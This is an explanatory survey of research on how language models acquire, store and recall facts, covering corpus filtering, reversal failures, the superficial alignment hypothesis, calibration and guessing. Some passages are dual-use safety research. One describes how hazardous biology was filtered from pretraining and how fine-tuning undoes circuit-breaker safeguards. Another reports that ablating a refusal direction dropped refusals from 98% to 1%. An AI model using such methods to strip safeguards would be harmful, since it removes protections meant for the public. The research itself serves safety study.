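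But average test scores can hide losses in small groups of documents. FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of African American Language of the corpora Deas and colleagues examined, at 0.0009% of documents. Developers who choose a corpus by average test scores would not notice this low share unless one of the tests used the dialect.

### Facts in other languages

Filters for English text are imperfect, so even an English corpus contains some text in other languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this text to study how a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They asked the model about each fact in every language at checkpoints throughout pretraining, and counted the documents that named both the subject and the answer.

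Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose after that. Accuracy in most other languages stayed much lower. It stopped improving very early in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but improved for much longer in Catalan, French and Spanish.

Frequency explained most of the pattern. Across all the languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. Frequency was less reliable for predicting whether the model knew a particular fact. The team predicted that the model would know every fact above a cutoff count, using the best cutoff for each language, and was right 84% of the time in Greek but only 60% in Spanish.

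Many of the errors were facts that the model knew in a language even though they were rare in that language. There were 384 of these in Catalan and 209 in Arabic, but only 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute them mostly to the model learning facts from English pages and being able to use them in the other language. This happened mainly with names and with answers from a short list, such as continents and religions.

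A shared alphabet helped more than shared ancestry. Results in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving with more training. Results in Greek, which is distantly related to English but has its own alphabet, stalled early. Names often look alike in languages that share a script, such as "Bulgaria" in English and "Bulgària" in Catalan.

Some of this apparent carry-over may be lucky guessing. The counts are also unreliable for languages that share a script, since a search for "France" and "Paris" finds both English and French pages. And the test included only facts that could be asked in 12 languages. Knowledge that people have written down only in Korean or Catalan has no English version to carry over, so the real gap for local facts is probably wider.

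### Why knowledge ends before the cutoff date

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, after which they collected no more data, but each source has its own cutoff. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, its extra maths pages to September 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia only to March 2023.

A model's knowledge of a source can be older than the date of the copy it trained on. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well models predicted each version. They call the month a model predicts best its effective cutoff for that source. The RedPajama model had trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but it best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

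This happened because more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023. New crawls pick up old copies of articles from other websites, and the programs that remove duplicates often miss copies with small differences. The developers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their corpus still contained many of its articles.

Repetition can correct this. Models trained on the Pile, an older corpus that included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, had an effective cutoff close to that month. When researchers removed the repeats and retrained, the cutoff moved earlier. When pages were near copies, Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled version, which should help. But they compared pages only within separate batches, so they may have missed many pairs.

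Newer models have the same problem. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on questions about dated events. Its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, although OpenAI gives a cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021, and it went on answering questions about later events instead of declining. Part of the lag may arise because people keep writing about an event for years, so fewer pages have been written about the last few months before a cutoff.

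### How a corpus teaches common falsehoods

Filtered text still contains mistakes, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them. Suppose 100 pages discuss whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and 60 wrongly say yes. The model minimises its prediction error by giving "yes" a probability of 60%. If it always picks the most probable answer, it will be wrong every time, although 40% of its sources were right.

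Filtering can lower or raise the share of pages that wrongly answer "yes". If a quality filter removes half of the wrong pages and none of the right ones, that share falls to 43% and the model answers correctly. If the publishers of half of the right pages opt out instead, the share rises to 75%.

TruthfulQA, published in 2021 by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, tests language models on 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Larger models generally gave fewer truthful answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the popular errors better. Most of those models had not been further trained as assistants. Developers now select training pages more strictly and tune their models after pretraining, so the finding about size does not directly apply to current assistants.

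In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the model trained without the blocked sites was noticeably worse at rejecting claims altered to deceive a model. The team suspects that newspaper articles help models resist such claims, but did not test this separately. If the team is right, opt-outs by careful news outlets could make models easier to deceive without changing their general scores.

### Removing a subject on purpose

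Most of the evidence so far compares facts, languages or dates that differ in many ways at once. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Deep Ignorance* by removing one subject from the corpus and training again from scratch. They removed biology that could help someone cause serious harm, to learn whether a model never trained on it could be safe to release.

Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They measured the missing knowledge with a public set of four-choice biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version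 in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but kept some ability. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not drop. Because the filter was deliberately too broad, the experiment cannot show which of the removed documents mattered, but it does show that removing them caused the gap.

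Fan and colleagues also removed about 8% of their corpus, with almost no effect on general knowledge. The results probably differ because the same facts usually remain on other sites when a publisher opts out, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed their subject wherever it appeared.

The filtered models could still understand and use the information when it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant summary. They lacked only the stored facts, so a search tool would undo much of the protection.

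Adding false information worked less well than leaving out true information. O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents rewritten to contain incorrect biology into the last part of pretraining, but this did not make the models more ignorant, and further training on such documents often raised their scores. The team suspects that the documents, each rewritten separately, did not present a consistent false picture. Popular misconceptions are more consistent because thousands of people repeat the same ones.

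The filtered models also resisted learning what they had missed, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The team compared its filter with one of the best of these, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject it has learned. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened that safeguard and brought the knowledge back. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models, which had no knowledge of the subject to recover.

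## The case that many gaps are failures to recall stored facts

A language model asked for the capital of Washington state may answer Seattle while also giving a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), which gives this example, found the same pattern on questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time but in its top five 57.9% of the time.

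Some researchers conclude that many wrong answers concern facts that a model has stored in its weights but fails to recall when asked an ordinary question. If they are right, better post-training or more reasoning before answering could fix errors that seem to require more training text or a larger model.

The top-five figure is weak evidence for this, because a model could list five cities in Washington and include the right one by luck. A better test would first establish that the model has stored the fact.

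### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test of this kind called WikiProfile. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact links two things. A direct question mentions the one that comes first on the page, and the answer is the other. A reverse question swaps the two.

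One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Two prompts test whether a model has encoded this. The first gives the model the page up to the club's name and has it continue the text. The second replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the venue, because a model tuned as an assistant may continue the passage in some other sensible way.

Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two ask in different words where Oasis played its first show, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

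The model answers every question eight times and another model marks the answers. The grade for a question leaves out evasive and partly correct answers:

$$g(q)=\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers}+\text{incorrect answers}}$$

A model counts as encoding a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage. It counts as knowing the fact only if it scores above 0.5 on all four open questions without the passage. Calderon and colleagues ask the four open questions both with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. They never allow thinking in the encoding test, where it might help the model work out a fact it had not stored.

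In a made-up example, a model completes the Oasis passage correctly seven times out of eight, so it has encoded the fact. It names the Boardwalk in six of its eight answers to each direct question, but names Oasis in only two of eight answers to one of the reverse questions. That one low grade means the model does not know the fact without thinking. The fact's profile is "recall with thinking" if thinking raises all four grades above 0.5, and "recall failure" if it doesn't.

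The team tested 13 models. The table gives the share of facts with each profile for four of them:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 85.2% | 23.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 13.0% | 31.6% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 0.5% | 8.6% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
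| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 0.9% | 36.2% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, had encoded 95% and 98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 34% and 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking before answering let models trained to do so recover 40 to 65% of such facts. The larger Gemma 3 models had encoded far more facts than the smallest one, but they also had more recall failures.

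The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact but all four to know it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, would encode $1-0.1^2=99\%$ of facts but know only $0.9^4=66\%$. A real model's results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller but could still be substantial.

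### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. They conclude that leading models have learned most of the rare facts but have trouble recalling them. If so, at least in large models, easier recall may partly explain the rise in accuracy with document counts that Kandpal and colleagues found. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, had a far larger gap in encoding between rare and popular facts.

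The scoring rule also makes this contrast look sharper. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 85% chance for a rare one, it would encode nearly all the facts in both groups but know 81% of the popular ones and 52% of the rare ones. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in a corpus.

### Reversed questions

Earlier work also found failures on reverse questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. Given a description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but almost never if the name had come first.

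They found a similar pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Models can reverse such relations when the fact is in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise traces the problem to word order, and reports that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. But many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on reversed text as well as the original, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

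On WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. The gap disappeared with multiple-choice questions, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed versions. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models must have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice result has another explanation. Once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from the band and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which requires only the forward link. Berglund and colleagues' results also suggest that the reverse link may not exist. When the name had come before the description in training, prompting with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one, so the test showed no sign that the model had stored the name but failed to recall it.

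In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined whether models that had learned to answer reversed questions internally link a fact to its reverse. The models had been trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. When training never hid the first item of a fact, so the model never had to predict it, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0%. Even in successful models, the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably match them. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, though a more complicated link between them is possible.

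Standard training can sometimes produce the reverse answer as well. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversal tasks from almost zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data.

The number of recall failures depends on what counts as one fact. WikiProfile tests encoding only in the forward direction, so it counts a reverse link the model never learned as a failure of recall. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four open questions for about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but it failed a direct question for only 17%. The 17% is better evidence of failed recall, because in those cases the model could supply the answer when given the passage leading up to it, but not when asked a question in the same direction.

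### Right answers that the model never gives

Researchers can search an open model's internal activations for knowledge that it doesn't express in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or made a product. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

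They then scored the answers in several ways. Some scores came from the model's output, such as the probability of producing the answer or of calling it true when asked. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that learned from separate questions to recognise right answers by the model's activations. The measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer, in which the right one scores higher:

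$$K=\frac{\text{pairs with the right answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Gemma 2 9B, for example, had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses". Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. The output probabilities ordered three of them correctly, so $K$ was 0.375. The probe scored both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its $K$ was 1.

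Across the three models, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. But the probe only has to recognise whether a supplied answer is right, which is easier than producing one. It was also trained on the same four kinds of question used in the test, so it may have learned what right answers tend to look like. In the Volvo example, both right answers repeat a word from the question. The result suggests that the model had information about the answer that it didn't use, though that information may not amount to a complete stored fact.

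### How thinking helps

Reasoning can bring out some of these answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested the version of Olmo 3 7B that reasons before it answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It got 41.4% right when they prevented it from reasoning and 55.1% when they let it reason.

Such questions usually don't need several steps of logic, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. The first is that thinking gives the model more computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original, accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with no reasoning. The repeated sentence contains no information about the answer, so the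 extra computation must have helped. More filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, and it never matched real reasoning.

Second, the model recalls related facts that lead it to the answer. The team extracted these facts from the reasoning and removed any statement that revealed the answer. When they put the remaining facts in the prompt and turned reasoning off, the model regained most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how often at least one of several answers was right. But when the model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

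On WikiProfile, thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. This could happen even if the model stores only the forward link, since it can list candidate answers, such as bands from Manchester, and check where each one started. Thinking models recovered a much smaller share of the facts they had not encoded, at most about 20%, so most of the benefit seems to depend on what they have stored.

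### Training a model to recall

If the facts are in the weights, training should be able to improve recall without teaching new facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Beyond Reasoning*. Their models had to give a short answer with no reasoning, and a judge model scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The team removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions.

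Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, and OLMo 2 7B from 22.8% to 36.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers left Llama at 29.5%, and DPO left it at 30.5%. Models trained on one set of questions also improved on others, with SimpleQA as the main exception.

To see which facts the training had made easier to recall, the team took questions that the original model had first answered wrongly and sampled 128 answers to each from that model. They call the number of correct answers the fact's accessibility. When the original model was right 9 to 16 times out of 128, the trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time. When the original was never right, the trained model answered 6 to 13% of the questions correctly.

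The team also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the originals did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the originals nearly caught up. Training therefore seems to have made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce, though with 256 attempts some of those answers will be lucky guesses.

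The hardest training questions were the most useful. The model never answered about 18% of the training questions correctly in 128 samples, yet training on these alone gave 83% of the improvement from training on all the questions. Training on an equally large set of questions that the model usually got right gave only 31%.

The training method helps to explain this. For each question the model writes five answers, and the strength with which training encourages or discourages an answer depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the others in the group:

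$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A correct answer's $A_i$ is 2 if it is the only correct one of five, but 0.5 if four are correct, so a rare success has a large effect. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. Rare successes can occur even on questions with no correct answer in 128 attempts, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 200 will be missing from 128 samples about half the time. Training draws 40 answers to each question over eight passes, which gives an 18% chance of producing that answer at least once, even if its probability never rises.

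It is less clear why reinforcing some facts makes unrelated ones easier to recall. The models may have learned to state their answers more clearly, which would raise their scores without improving recall. When people checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, they marked 56 and 64 correct, a gain of 8. The judge model accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14, because it rejected more right answers among those from before training. The sample is too small to correct the main results, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from clearer answers.

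### Facts that may really be missing

WikiProfile's high encoding rates apply to Wikipedia facts, which a model is especially likely to have seen. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that even small models could take the test. Even their rare facts come from Wikipedia pages, though little-read ones, and many facts about local history or minor research have no page at all. Li's largest model may have failed to describe the work of a little-cited computer scientist because the information was not in its weights.

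The encoding test may also count good guesses as encoded facts. A passage of about 100 words on a young Manchester band narrows down the possible venues, so a model that had never read about the gig might still name a well-known local club. The team rejected facts that seemed easy to guess and barred thinking, but a model can combine clues without writing out its reasoning. None of the 13 models has a public corpus, but researchers could measure how often such guesses succeed by giving the passages to an open model such as Olmo 3 and searching its corpus for each fact. If the model often completed passages correctly when the facts were missing from its corpus, it would be inferring them.

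SimpleQA is the clearest case in which training for recall did not help. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Llama's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, and the other two models barely changed. The team attributes this to the models being right too rarely to earn rewards. They saw a similar problem on Natural Questions, when rewarding only answers that exactly matched the expected wording raised Llama's score by just 2 points.

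But a model will also rarely earn a reward for a fact it has not stored, so the training result fits both explanations. When Ma and Hewitt trained a model with 20 billion parameters to reason its way to trivia answers, its score rose by 9.9 points on TriviaQA but only 0.6 on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much more on SimpleQA from meaningless filler alone, so it must have stored some of the answers it had failed to give. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters probably lack most of those answers.

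## Whether tuning changes what a model knows or only what it says

Reinforcement learning can make stored facts easier to recall. Some researchers go further and hold that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

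Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They used no preference data. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

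That is impressive for 1,000 examples, but the crowd workers chose the answers they preferred, and nobody counted how many facts each model got right. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used benchmarks with correct answers instead. Performance kept improving significantly as they added fine-tuning examples. With suitable post-training, models also became much better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions. The paper calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

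### How much information tuning adds

Part of this disagreement is about words, since the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score on a task:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length of }P:\ \text{score of }P\text{ on }T\text{ using }\theta\ \ge\ \delta\}$$

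Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the model's weights, which the program can use without adding to its length. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the team tried many programs and kept the shortest ones that worked. They mostly used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before the developers mixed in the instruction data that complicates other comparisons.

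On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the unmodified models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That many bits would hold the attributes of only about 93 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, so the program can't have added much knowledge to the model.

Higher scores can require a much longer program. The best maths score the team could get from the pretrained SmolLM3 was 58.4%, and that took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, the same model reached 82.8%, and extending the program beyond about a kilobyte hardly improved the score.

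Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. The results fit this conclusion, but the best score also rose by 24 points after post-training. Part of that rise may have come from the post-training data, which included the benchmark's training questions. Some of it could also disappear if someone found a better program for the pretrained model. The definition also doesn't limit how long a program can be and still count as superficial, so people who accept all these results could still disagree about the hypothesis.

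*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a stricter test that allows changes only to the model's output layer. These changes made a base model safe and non-toxic, but it still fell short of the tuned model on the maths problems in GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since other programs of the same length or shorter got better results on maths.

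### Stored facts before and after tuning

A model could keep skills such as maths and translation through tuning while losing facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for facts inside models. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had gone through SFT alone or all of post-training.

To find where a model stores a fact, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model has to label each one true or false. The team first recorded its internal activations on the true statement. They then ran the false one again and again, each time replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the recorded one. For each replacement they measured

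$$M=\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If a replacement raises $M$ a lot, that place in the network carries the knowledge that decides the answer. Repeating this at every place maps where the facts are.

Tuning hardly changed the maps. For Llama, the correlation between the base model's map and the fully tuned model's was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, including one from the fine-tuning data. When the team put the base model's activations into the tuned model, they almost always worked as well as the tuned model's own. Putting the tuned model's activations into the base model often failed, so tuning had apparently added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

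The maps are coarse, though, because each one averages over dozens or hundreds of simple statements, and the team set values in the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing them. A model could lose many individual facts, especially obscure ones, without changing the average much.

Du and colleagues also looked for a truthfulness direction, the average difference between a model's activations on true and false statements. A classifier built from the base model's direction could tell true from false in the fully tuned Llama about as well as one built from the tuned model's own, with differences under four percentage points. The refusal direction transferred poorly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests, but only 1% after the team removed its own refusal direction from its activations. Removing the base model's refusal direction instead left the rate at 95%. Tuning had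 preserved how the model represents truth but created a largely new mechanism for refusal, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

A model can retain information through post-training but use it less well. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes causal experiments across checkpoints in which models had to judge a text. After post-training, the model's representation of the text still contained the information needed for the judgement, but the model drew on that representation differently when processing the question, and its judgement got worse. The change involved weights in the early layers, so it affected more than output format. In Gemma 3 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3, less of the information reached the point where the model gives its answer. The hypothesis therefore held for the models' representations of the text but not for the models as a whole.

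This makes forgetting hard to measure. A drop in score, such as Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's on PopQA in the last stage of training, could mean that the weights have lost some facts, that the model has stopped giving them as answers, or both. Running the WikiProfile test on each checkpoint could distinguish the two, because the test checks whether a model can still complete the original passage.

Tuning could plausibly make a model lose some knowledge. Fine-tuning usually uses small batches, which made models forget much faster in Chang and colleagues' pretraining experiments. But it also tends to use smaller updates, which slow forgetting. Either way, facts that appear often in the corpus should survive, and weakly stored ones are most at risk.

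### Teaching new facts in fine-tuning

Developers might try to fill a gap in a model's knowledge by adding the missing facts to the fine-tuning data. Zorik Gekhman and others tested this in the 2024 paper *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Their models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. After learning the unfamiliar facts, the models gave more false answers to other questions, including some about facts they had previously known. If the harm comes only after the model has fitted the unfamiliar examples, stopping training early should limit it.

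Gekhman and colleagues put the harm down to overfitting. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, offer a more specific explanation, and it applies even when the model saw every fact in pretraining. When someone asks for a person's occupation, the model can use what it has stored about that person. It can also take a shortcut and name a common occupation, such as actor. In the small one-layer model that they analyse mathematically, the score of each possible answer $a$ is a weighted mix of the two:

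$$\text{score}(a)=w\,S(a)+(1-w)\,G(a)$$

$S(a)$ is the support for answer $a$ from the person's name, $G(a)$ is the support from the type of question, and $w$ is the share of the model's attention on the name.

Suppose the question is about a little-known painter. In this invented example, the name gives "painter" a support of 4 and "actor" 0, while the word "occupation" gives "painter" 1 and "actor" 3. With $w$ at 0.5, "painter" wins by 2.5 to 1.5. If $w$ drops to 0.2, "actor" wins by 2.4 to 1.6, although the stored fact hasn't changed. For a famous painter whose name gives "painter" a support of 10, "painter" would still win with $w$ at 0.2, by 2.8 to 2.4.

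Fine-tuning moves $w$ towards whichever part of the question better predicts the answer. If a training question is about an obscure actor's occupation, his name predicts little and the word "occupation" predicts "actor" fairly well, so the model learns to attend less to names in every question about occupations. Training on famous people has the opposite effect.

To test this in a real model, the team took PopQA questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and split them in half by how well known their subjects were. One model was tuned on the popular half, with questions such as which country Chrysler is from, and another on the obscure half, with questions such as what Edwin Wallock's occupation was. The test questions all had other answers, so repeating the ones from tuning could not help. The model tuned on popular subjects got 44.5% right, the one tuned on obscure subjects 37.4%,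 and the untuned model 20.1%.

Both kinds of tuning helped, probably because the model learned how to answer short questions. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the model tuned on popular subjects did better on the rest. The explanation predicts this result, though one might expect practice on obscure subjects to help more with obscure questions. The model tuned on popular subjects also paid more attention to the names in the questions.

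The advantage held on ordinary datasets. On history questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a Llama model scored 61.4% after tuning on the half of the data it knew best, 55.6% after tuning on the half it knew least, and 58.8% after tuning on the full set. On PopQA and a similar dataset, tuning on a random half of the data worked nearly as well as tuning on the popular half, so a reasonable number of familiar examples seems to prevent most of the harm.

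Later results suggest that the training method matters as much as the choice of facts. When Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve recall, the hardest questions were the most useful. SFT trains the model to give a supplied answer whether or not the model has stored the fact. Reinforcement learning strengthens only answers the model has produced itself, so it is less likely to teach the model to make things up.

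This could be a problem for the many SFT datasets in which a stronger model writes the answers. GPT-4.1 has probably stored many facts that a 7-billion-parameter model hasn't, and the smaller model, when trained on GPT-4.1's answers, learns to state such facts fluently without having stored them. Some developers try to counter this by training models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. To do so, they need to know what each model has stored, and the right examples for one model will be wrong for a larger one.

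### Why tuned models are too sure

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that found tuned models are often less well calibrated than their base versions and tend to be overconfident.

Pretraining encourages calibration because of its objective. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" the rest. If the model gives "yes" a probability $p$, its average loss is

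$$-0.6\log p-0.4\log(1-p)$$

The loss is smallest, at 0.67, when $p$ is exactly 0.6. If $p$ were 0.9, the loss would be 0.98. The model therefore minimizes its loss by matching the frequency in its corpus, even where most pages repeat a misconception.

Tuning for reward has no such balance. The DPO formula for implicit reward, turned around, gives the model that tuning aims for:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

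On a group of similar questions, the old model might give one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, with each answer correct that often. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the likelier answer earns 0.6 on average and the other 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the likelier answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. This raises its probability to 92%, although it is still correct only 60% of the time.

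The reward can also favour confident wording directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Jixuan Leng and others found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Raters who can't check a fact may well prefer the answer that sounds sure, and even a slight preference can greatly reduce hedging. If raters pick the confident version 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that used to hedge half its answers would hedge fewer than 2% of them if tuning fully reached its target. Real training usually stops well short of that target, but it still pushes the model to hedge less.

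It is less clear what changes inside the model. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make a model more or less confident in its predictions without changing their order. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar strengths, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence between the models.

Developers could instead reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly. The model would state a confidence $c$ with each answer and receive $1-(c-z)^2$ points, where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 0.76 on average by stating 60%, but 0.60 by claiming certainty. This method works only for questions whose answers a program or a judge can check, which excludes much of what people ask an assistant.

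### Why models guess

Even a perfectly calibrated model will guess if guessing pays. In 2025 Adam Kalai and others argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward it, because they mark "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and declining earns nothing. For a model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is

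$$E=p-c\,(1-p)$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and errors have no penalty, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which beats the zero for declining. If an error loses 3 points, the same guess averages $0.1-2.7=-2.6$ points, and the model should decline. With a penalty of $c$ points, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right, $p$, is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

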